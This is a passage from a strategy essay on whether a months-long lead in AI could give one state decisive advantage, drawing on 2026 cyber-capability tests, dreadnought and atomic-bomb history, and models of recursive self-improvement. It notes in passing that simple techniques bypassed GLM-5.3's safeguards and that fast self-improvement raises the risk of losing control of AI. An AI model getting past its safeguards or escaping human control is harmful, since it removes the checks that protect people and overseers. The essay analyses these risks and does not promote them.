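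Reliability matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent and had a 10% chance of success, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With a 60% chance per attempt, an attacker would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The attacker with the more reliable model has a much greater advantage against defenders who notice the first failure, because an attacker who fails once may not get another try.

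### What those months gave the leader

The next Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and delayed publishing its weights by two weeks because of its hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Mythos. By that measure, the United States was the only country with the capability for four to five months after the April announcement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by about four months.

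GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models of its time. The security company Irregular found that it completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Reaching the April threshold did not close the gap, but anyone could now download a model that came close to Mythos on at least one test. Anthropic also found that fairly simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards.

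Some defenders had used the time well. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. A company that controls its own software and can send out updates quickly could make a lasting improvement in a few months.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Even if we count only from the April announcement, maintainers working at that pace would need more than ten months to clear the list, which is twice as long as the lead lasted. Anthropic expected the pace to improve, since most of the reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days to respond. But some maintainers had asked the company to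 slow down because they couldn't keep up. Users also remain exposed until they install the repairs.

The same capability can therefore have several use times. Four or five months was enough to strengthen one browser but not to secure the world's software. The gains still accumulate, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the follower catches up.

Much of this work gave the United States no advantage over China. A Chinese bank that runs Linux can install the same repairs as an American one. The exceptions are repairs to private systems and the head start Anthropic's partners got over foreign competitors in learning to work with such a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap as preparation time for defenders, a more modest benefit than power over a rival.

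An attacker might have gained more from the same months, because the theft of secrets can't be undone and hidden access to a network can last until someone discovers it. There is no public evidence that the United States used the models in this way against China. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as dangers to the country's critical infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used them against it. Successful spying might leave no public evidence, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that nothing happened.

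### When the old count stops working

HMS *Dreadnought* is an older example of a threshold that upset a measure of parity. In 1889 Britain adopted a rule that its navy should match the next two largest combined, which meant counting battleships. By the early 1900s it had roughly twice as many battleships as Germany. *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. Older battleships could neither match its long-range fire nor easily escape it, and naval planners soon began to count dreadnoughts separately.

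Britain's lead over Germany in total battleships was about as large in 1907 as it had been before. But Britain had one dreadnought and Germany had none, and most of Britain's existing advantage was in older ships that had suddenly lost much of their value. Critics complained that Britain had thrown away its own lead. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the dreadnought design through, could reply that the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, so the older ships would have lost that value anyway.

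Germany's first dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after Britain's *Dreadnought*. This lead was almost six times as long as Northland's, but it didn't give Britain a decisive advantage. Britain needed a fleet of dreadnoughts to defeat the German navy. Each usually took about two years to build, and German shipyards had started on their own by the summer of 1907. By October 1909 Britain had four dreadnought battleships, and by 1914 its advantage over Germany was roughly three to two.

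*Dreadnought* therefore changed the naval balance but did not decide it. The number of older battleships on each side almost immediately became a poor measure of strength, and Britain's 34-month lead over Germany was also a poor guide to the balance in 1914. Shipbuilding capacity was probably a better guide, since it determined how quickly each side could build the new type. Compute may play a similar part in AI if the value of a new capability depends on how many copies of a model a state can run.

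### Many small steps

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels. Progress may be continuous enough that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but would have only a modest advantage over one at level 29, in which case a short lead wouldn't be enough. People who want to race seem to assume instead that at some level $N$, AI can defeat anyone who has only reached level $N-1$.

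Many small steps can add up to a large gap if the leader takes them quickly. If the follower is six months behind, the gap is whatever the leader gained in those six months. That is six levels if the leader gains one level a month, and 15 if it gains two and a half. In this example, a 15-level gap is enough for dominance, even though no single step was decisive.

Amadori and colleagues quote a version of this reply from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted superintelligence within the decade. He thinks that during a rapid enough burst of progress, a lead of months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. That conclusion follows if progress is that fast, but whether automated research could produce such a burst is a separate question.

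The reply also changes how long the advantage lasts. An advantage from passing a single threshold lasts until the follower crosses it too, while an advantage from speed lasts as long as the leader maintains its pace. If Northland sped up from one level a month to two and a half, then slowed down after six months, the gap would reach 15 levels and immediately start to shrink. Northland would need to keep up the faster pace for another two months to complete a two-month plan while 15 levels ahead.

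Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that a leader could build such a gap. Each advance may take more compute and data than the last, while a follower can distil or steal the leader's models. They cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which AI companies are at about level two or three, while only level five would stop a determined attempt at theft by a powerful state. A stolen model would shorten Northland's lead at once, although Southland would still need the skill and compute to use it. A rival that expected to lose everything might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

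Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think a decisive advantage would necessarily follow even if AI could improve itself very quickly. The leading state would have to stay in control of its AI, and very rapid progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for the leader not to race, but it does little to reassure the follower, which might face either a dominant rival or an AI that nobody controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count preventive war among the risks if states merely believe that AGI would be decisive.

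## What would self-improving AI do to a short lead?

Suppose Northland and Southland still have equal numbers of chips, but Northland's lead is now only three months. In **recursive self-improvement**, AI does AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. This could greatly widen the gap in capability between the two states even if Northland's lead stayed exactly three months long.

The process starts when a developer uses its AI models for AI research. The models find a better training method, which raises software efficiency, so the same chips produce a more capable model or run more copies of an equally good one. The developer then uses the better model or the extra copies for research, and they find the next improvement sooner.

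A data centre running 1,000 AI researchers could run 2,000 without new chips if they discovered how to run each researcher on half the compute. Progress would accelerate if the 2,000 found the next halving faster than the 1,000 found the first. If the next halving were more than twice as hard to find, progress would slow down despite the larger workforce. This feedback loop is much weaker in human research, because a better model doesn't produce more human researchers.

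### A fixed lag and a growing ratio

To compare the two countries we need a measure of capability whose ratios mean something, so let $C$ be effective compute, not points on an index. Under steady exponential growth the leader has $C(t)=C_0e^{gt}$, and a follower $L$ months behind has what the leader had $L$ months ago. The leader's advantage is

$$\frac{C(t)}{C(t-L)}=e^{gL}.$$

The date $t$ cancels, so a fixed lag means a fixed ratio. If effective compute doubles every six months, a three-month lag always means a ratio of 1.41.

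Now suppose that growth speeds up as capability rises, and heads for a finite date $T$. The simplest curve of this kind is $C(t)=A/(T-t)$. Southland follows the same curve three months later, so its own date is $T+3$, and Northland's advantage is

$$\frac{A/(T-t)}{A/(T+L-t)}=1+\frac{L}{T-t}.$$

| Months until the leader reaches $T$ | Ratio under steady growth | Ratio under accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
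| 24 | 1.41 | 1.125 |
| 12 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4 |

The lag is three months in every row, whether we measure it backward or forward, but Northland's advantage grows from an eighth to fourfold, mostly in the last two months. If effective compute translates into power, this is the kind of rapid shift that creates a commitment problem.

The formula means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the formula stops it, such as a limit on how much capability anyone can get from a given number of chips. Nothing actually becomes infinite on date $T$. Suppose Northland reaches that limit one month before $T$, when it is four times as capable as Southland. Northland stops there, but Southland keeps improving. The ratio falls to 3 after one month, 2 after two months, and 1 after three months, when Southland catches up.

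A higher limit would raise the peak of Northland's advantage without making the advantage last longer. If Northland reached the limit only a week before $T$, it would be about 14 times as capable as Southland, but Southland would still catch up three months later. The effects of what Northland did in the meantime might outlast its advantage.

Upland and Lowland have equally good models, but Upland has five times as many chips. Once both reach the limit on software improvement, Upland still has five times as much effective compute. Any earlier lead in software no longer matters, and the input ratio describes the whole difference between them.

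### When would growth accelerate?

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the **returns to research effort**. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define $r$ as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. They say that if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth accelerates when $r$ is above 1.

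An example shows why 1 is the dividing line. Suppose a laboratory has done 100 units of research, and its AI researchers now do 10 units a month. Doubling the total takes 10 months. The next doubling needs 200 more units, but the researchers also do more each month because their output rises with software efficiency. To keep the arithmetic simple, their pace in the table changes only at each doubling.

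| Returns ($r$) | First doubling of research | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |

With $r$ at 1, the researchers work twice as fast just as the next doubling needs twice as much work. With $r$ at 2, software efficiency quadruples each time, so the researchers outrun the growing difficulty. In symbols, if $Q$ is the total research done so far,

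$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=kQ^r.$$

When $r$ is 2, $Q$ follows the curve $A/(T-t)$ exactly. Software efficiency follows the square of that curve, so the ratios of 1.125, 2 and 4 become 1.27, 4 and 16.

The value of $r$ for AI research is very uncertain. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated returns in several fields of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their central figures were about 0.8 for a chess program and 1.4 for computer vision, with wide error ranges. Eth and Davidson think $r$ is more likely than not to be above 1 for AI. But the data come from years when people did the research and their compute for experiments grew each year, so returns on a fixed stock of chips could be lower.

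The returns also determine how much an advantage in compute matters. With human researchers, chips only run the experiments, but with AI researchers, they also run the researchers. Suppose Upland and Lowland start the loop on the same day with the same model, but Upland has nine times as much spare compute and does nine times as much research. This multiplies $k$ by nine in the equation and divides the time left until $T$ by nine. If Lowland is 27 months from $T$, Upland is three months away, so Upland's lead grows from zero to 24 months.

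That is an upper limit, because some of the work would overlap and Lowland could copy Upland's discoveries. If nine times the compute produced only three times the useful research, Upland would be nine months from $T$ and 18 months ahead. Even so, if the loop works, equal models are weak evidence that two states with very unequal compute will stay level.

### How much progress fits into three months?

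Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a very fast self-improvement loop in *Situational Awareness*. He expected developers to run perhaps 100 million AI researchers on the chips they would have by about 2027. He estimated that better algorithms had been roughly tripling effective compute each year, and he thought AI researchers could plausibly make this progress ten times faster, fitting a decade of it into a year. He didn't expect the speed-up to be proportional to the number of researchers, because they would have to share the compute for experiments.

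At that pace, software would advance as much in three months as it used to in 30. A three-month lag, which used to mean a ratio of about 1.3, would then mean about 18. This is the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive. The weakest step is the tenfold speed-up, which is a judgement about how severe the bottlenecks would be and doesn't follow from the number of researchers.

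Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated probabilities for the speed of this loop in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their model starts when AI can fully replace human researchers, and $r$ falls as software approaches its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A three-month lead would then equal more than nine months of progress at the earlier pace in the milder case, and more than 30 months in the faster one. Nine months is about the largest lag that Chinese models plausibly have now, so a three-month lead wouldn't obviously be decisive in the milder case.

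Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, had argued in 2019 that a short lead could be decisive even if the loop was not sudden. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* starts from the researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Progress would be continuous, with many projects close together. Kokotajlo still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because so much technological change would happen during even a short lead. On Christiano's range, a three-month lead would be worth 2.5 to 25 years of industrial progress.

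This argument holds only if the lead stays the same length in calendar time while everything else speeds up. If the follower also learned to copy ten times faster, a three-month lead would shrink to about nine days, and the ratio between the two sides would not change. Some ways of copying would probably speed up, since a follower can use AI to work out how a rival's model was made. Others might not. Hiring a rival's researchers still takes as long as it did before, and if AI does the research, there may be fewer people worth hiring.

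### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers can think of new training methods much faster than they can test them. Most ideas fail, and a developer finds out which ones work by training models and comparing the results. If a developer had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher would have a thousandth of the compute for experiments.

Because compute also limits progress, a thousandfold rise in research talent sped up progress only 25-fold in the AI Futures Project's model, even though the project assumed that each AI researcher was as productive as the best human ones. That is a fortieth of the speedup the model would have given if compute didn't matter.

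Even with a 25-fold speed-up, three months would bring 75 months, or over six years, of progress at the earlier pace. The total is smaller if only software speeds up while chips arrive at the usual rate. In the earlier example, where compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, three months would bring about three years of overall progress. So even if a bottleneck removes nearly all the benefit of a workforce a thousand times larger, a three-month lead can still be equivalent to several times China's current lag.

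Many economists would expect a tighter bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that whatever is essential but hard to improve limits growth. Automating most of a process makes the remaining parts more important, so an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly. In AI research, the hard-to-improve part could be experiments, long training runs or the few decisions that only people can make well.

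Much depends on how well extra researchers can replace missing compute. Economists measure this with the **elasticity of substitution**, written $\sigma$. If $\rho=(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ and researchers and experiments start out equally important, multiplying the researchers by $N$ speeds up research by

$$\left(\tfrac12N^{\rho}+\tfrac12\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The table shows the result for $N=1{,}000$. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of $N$.

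| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | Speed-up from 1,000 times the researchers | Earlier progress in three months | Speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 6 months | 2× |
| 0.71 | 5× | 15 months | 6× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 31 months | 32× |
| 1 | 32× | 8 years | No limit |

The AI Futures Project's 25-fold speed-up is near the bottom of this table. Small changes in $\sigma$ move the answer from a modest doubling to something close to Kokotajlo's scenario. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using ten years of data on four AI companies. Their baseline estimate was about 2.6, which would mean researchers can easily replace compute. When they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would make extra researchers almost useless.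 Four companies are too few to settle the value of $\sigma$, but the two estimates show that the key question is whether developers can test ideas on small models.

Budgets are another reason for caution. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. Economists often use shares of spending to estimate how much each input contributes. If labour contributes a seventh, a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up research by only $1000^{1/7}$, or about 2.7 times, even with $\sigma$ at 1. Three months would then bring about as much progress as eight months did before. Some of OpenAI's compute serves customers, so labour's share of research spending is probably higher than a seventh.

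Davidson answered several of these objections in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Better software lets each experiment use less compute, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. More capable researchers also choose better experiments and learn more from each one. Estimates of $\sigma$ from ordinary industries measure what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same kind, not when its workers become much cleverer and faster. These are good reasons to doubt a limit as low as twofold. They are weaker if experiments must grow with the frontier, because efficiency gains would then go toward larger experiments instead of more of them.

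Ideas also get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The condition that $r$ exceed 1 already allows for this difficulty, so it is not a separate reason to reject the loop. But a speed-up can still fade, because a laboratory that uses AI to work faster also uses up the easy discoveries faster.

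Training time sets another limit. If every new model takes three months to train, Southland is always about one model behind, and Northland can't use what its researchers discovered last week until the next run ends. Developers could shorten the runs or improve the tools around an existing model, but they would lose some capability. The training delay would probably smooth out the final months of the accelerating curve, where $T-t$ is shorter than a training run and the formula is least believable anyway.

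### The measurements of 2026

By May 2026 AI was doing much of the routine work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems that month, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level in the second quarter of 2026.

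Eight times as much code yields less than eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several economic models to the increase in code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. This assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked about 1.6 times as fast with AI, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

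OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments suggest.

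*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They did best at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. AI agents that do research run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments they design, so using them at this scale can make the compute bottleneck worse.

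Unlike the evidence above, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the pace of AI progress itself, and it is the most important evidence so far. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

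Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its newer models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models, which would hide some of it.

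METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the most important part of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public data are more ambiguous. As Mowshowitz points out, the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, and the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Such a jump might come from one unusually large model, and the pace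 could then fall back.

Anthropic's statements support METR's conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. An unpublished version of that August report had a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

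### Why doubling the pace takes much more than double the work

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses an economic model to explain how researchers can become ten times as productive while progress only doubles. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving software takes both researchers and experiments. If those also contribute equally, tripling the pace of software improvement without extra experiments requires $3^2=9$ times as much work from researchers, and doubling it requires four times as much.

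When AI speeds up progress, the easy ideas run out sooner. Before AI, laboratories kept up their pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. They can't hire twice as fast when AI doubles the pace, so AI has to contribute more each month to keep progress from slowing. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up for researchers today at about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found the results to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Cotra's tenfold figure also depends on METR's estimate that progress has doubled, so it can't confirm that estimate. The calculation does show that the compute bottleneck is compatible with a doubling of progress. If Cotra is right, the bottleneck has already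 absorbed most of a tenfold gain.

The AI Futures Project drew more dramatic conclusions. In August, it changed its forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). After METR's assessment, it calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in its scenario *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of its model had given this less than a 4% chance.

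They then asked when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would choose the AI with no human researchers over the world's best human researchers with no AI. One method of estimating this extrapolates the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

| What the forecast extends or models | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
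| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match today's 1.7 | February 2027 |

All of the update's forecasters now expect this level in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That date is plausible, but most of the estimates rest on the same company's data, so the closeness of the five results shouldn't add much confidence. The full model gives the earliest date and is one of the few methods to include the self-improvement loop. However, it had given today's pace a very low probability, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't work out why it had been wrong.

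Even without further acceleration, a doubled pace widens a lead if the follower doesn't share it. Suppose Southland starts six months behind, and Northland doubles its pace while Southland stays at the old one. After a year, Northland has made progress that would have taken two years at the old pace, and Southland has made one year's worth. Southland would now need 18 months to reach Northland's present level, so the forward-looking lag has tripled. The backward-looking lag, which headlines would report, has risen only from six months to nine, because Northland was at Southland's present level nine months ago.

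### How could anyone tell that the loop had begun?

Recursive self-improvement requires each new model to speed up research again, so the evidence for it would be research that keeps accelerating while spending on chips and people follows its old trend. Faster progress alone wouldn't show it, because more chips, more staff, a new training method or a one-time boost from an AI tool can also speed up research.

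On the curve $A/(T-t)$, each doubling of effective compute takes half as long as the one before, whereas under steady growth every doubling takes the same time. Starting 24 months from $T$, the first three doublings take 12, six and three months. An observer would want to see at least three before ruling out a lucky jump, but by then only three months would remain before $T$. An observer who waited for clear proof from the trend could therefore get it only when a three-month lead already gave the leader twice the follower's effective compute.

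A laboratory could find out sooner by randomly assigning some research projects to teams with its newest model and others to teams with last year's, giving both the same compute, and comparing how much each improved software efficiency. If the newest model produced larger gains, and the model built from those gains did better still, the laboratory would see the loop directly. Counting lines of code wouldn't be enough, because writing code may not be the bottleneck.

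The kind of work AI can do without people also matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". If models can write code but can't tell which research is worth doing, human judgement remains a bottleneck in self-improvement.

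By these standards, AI was clearly speeding up AI research in November 2026, but nobody had shown that the speed-up was compounding. METR's doubling covers a whole year, so we can't tell from it whether the pace was still rising at the end. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their model with an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. A rise like that over several more model releases, without a matching rise in compute, would be strong evidence that the loop had begun.

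A rival government would find it much harder to judge, because the evidence that persuaded METR concerned unreleased models and internal research data, which Anthropic kept out of the public report to avoid helping competitors. Southland could keep measuring a three-month lag between released models while Northland's researchers were already working with the next generation.

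## Would a short lead last long enough to be used?

The leading state has to turn a new capability into lasting power before its rival copies the capability, steals it or attacks. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, the best-documented case, lasted 49 months, six to eight times as long as the current American lead in AI models, but did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

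### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. Most American forecasts put the Soviet test much too late. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gave three forecasts in autumn 1945, ranging from five to 20 years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that it would take another five years, which was also too long but much closer.

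The historian Michael Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that a war-damaged economy could build a nuclear industry. Both obstacles slowed the Soviet programme, but Groves had not expected Stalin to force a whole economy to work around them.

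The CIA made a similar mistake. In July 1948 its director told President Truman, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that the Soviet Union would most probably complete a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The first Soviet test came less than 14 months after the estimate, instead of the expected five years. The CIA repeated the 1953 date five days before the test and, according to Burr (2009), again three weeks after it.

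Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes the error largely to the CIA analysts' belief that the Soviet Union had too little usable uranium ore, which they trusted over contrary evidence. From late 1946, an informant at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported large shipments of very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal. The works was soon sending 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The analysts calculated that this was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they decided that Soviet mines could not supply that much ore and kept their forecast. Soviet miners were already digging uranium in the Urals.

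The analysts had inferred a lead time from a rival's shortage of one input, and they were wrong by nearly four years. Chips are easier to count than underground ore, but ChinaTalk's highest estimate of China's compute is still more than twice its lowest.

Spies also shortened the monopoly. Burr reports that intelligence from the American programme saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Steury adds that Soviet scientists also benefited from knowing for certain that a bomb would work, which they didn't need spies to learn.

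### Why the monopoly didn't bring dominance

The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the monopoly, lists two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. American planners thought they needed about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). When Truman learned in 1947 how many bombs there actually were, someone in the room thought he looked "grim and gray".

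The existing bombs were also hard to use. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day, so preparing all 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs fell more than three kilometres away.

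In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that, if every planned bomb reached its target, attacks on 70 urban areas would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe. That army had about 175 divisions, and the Western allies could muster roughly ten against it.

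Truman was also reluctant to use the weapon again. He kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and hoped for a while that international control might emerge. In 1948 he told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb, but that he would if necessary.

The monopoly probably did make Stalin more careful. Soviet troops left Iran in 1946 after American pressure, and the Soviet Union dropped its demands for a share in the occupation of Japan and for control of the Turkish Straits. It still blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, but when the Western allies supplied the city by air, it accepted defeat rather than start a war. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to the American bomb, but notes that there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response during the blockade.

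The American lead in time ended with the Soviet test of August 1949, but the lead in number of weapons lasted for years. The Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953. Even so, one successful test changed what both sides did. According to Burr, it made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South and helped persuade American officials to propose a huge increase in military spending.

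### The hydrogen bomb and other short leads

A thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb gets much of its power from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The United States tested a thermonuclear device called Mike in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1953, "a scant nine months" later, as the CIA's historians put it in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

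The two devices were different achievements. Mike had two stages, with an atomic bomb compressing a separate store of fusion fuel. It was enormously powerful but far too big for an aircraft to carry. The Soviet device had a simpler design that limited its power, but an aircraft could drop it. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* dates the first Soviet two-stage test to November 1955.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Who led, and by how long |
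|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic explosion | July 1945 | August 1949 | United States, 49 months |
| Thermonuclear explosion | November 1952 | August 1953 | United States, 9 months |
| Two-stage explosion | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States, 37 months |
| Thermonuclear bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union, 6 months |

Depending on the milestone, the United States was nine months ahead of the Soviet Union in thermonuclear weapons, three years ahead, or behind. None of these leads gave either country control over the other, partly because both already had atomic bombs.

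The leader's success also helped the follower. In March 1954 the United States tested another very powerful bomb, and news of the explosion convinced Soviet scientists that a practical design existed. They had already ruled out the other designs they knew of, so they concluded that it must have two stages. Goncharov reports that they found the missing principle that March and April. When an AI company releases a model that can do something new, it similarly shows rivals that the capability is achievable.

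Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the years in which states acquired six strategic technologies. The second state acquired hydrogen bombs, satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles within about a year of the first. The gap was four years for atomic bombs and five for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. An AI lead of six to eight months would be ordinary on this list.

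Bostrom's conclusion depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One project will probably make that transition alone if it takes days or weeks, while several probably will if it takes years. If it takes months, either outcome is possible. Even in the fast case, the history of the atomic bomb is a reason to doubt that the leader could use its lead, since the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and still couldn't build enough of them before its monopoly ended.

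### From a model to an advantage

A trained model is a set of files. To gain power from it, a state needs chips to run many copies, factories for whatever the copies design, tests to show that the results work, and leaders willing to use them. Each of these takes time. Suppose a new weapon takes two months to design, six to set up production for, three to test and one to approve politically. If AI cuts the design work to a day, the total falls only from 12 months to about ten.

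Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a state could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. Ding and Dafoe think military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that robotics has advanced comparatively slowly, so AI may not speed up weapons manufacturing much in the short term.

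When numbers matter, a follower with more factories can overtake the leader. Suppose the leader starts production $L$ months before the follower and makes $r_1$ weapons a month, while the follower makes $r_2$. If the follower is faster, the two stocks are equal

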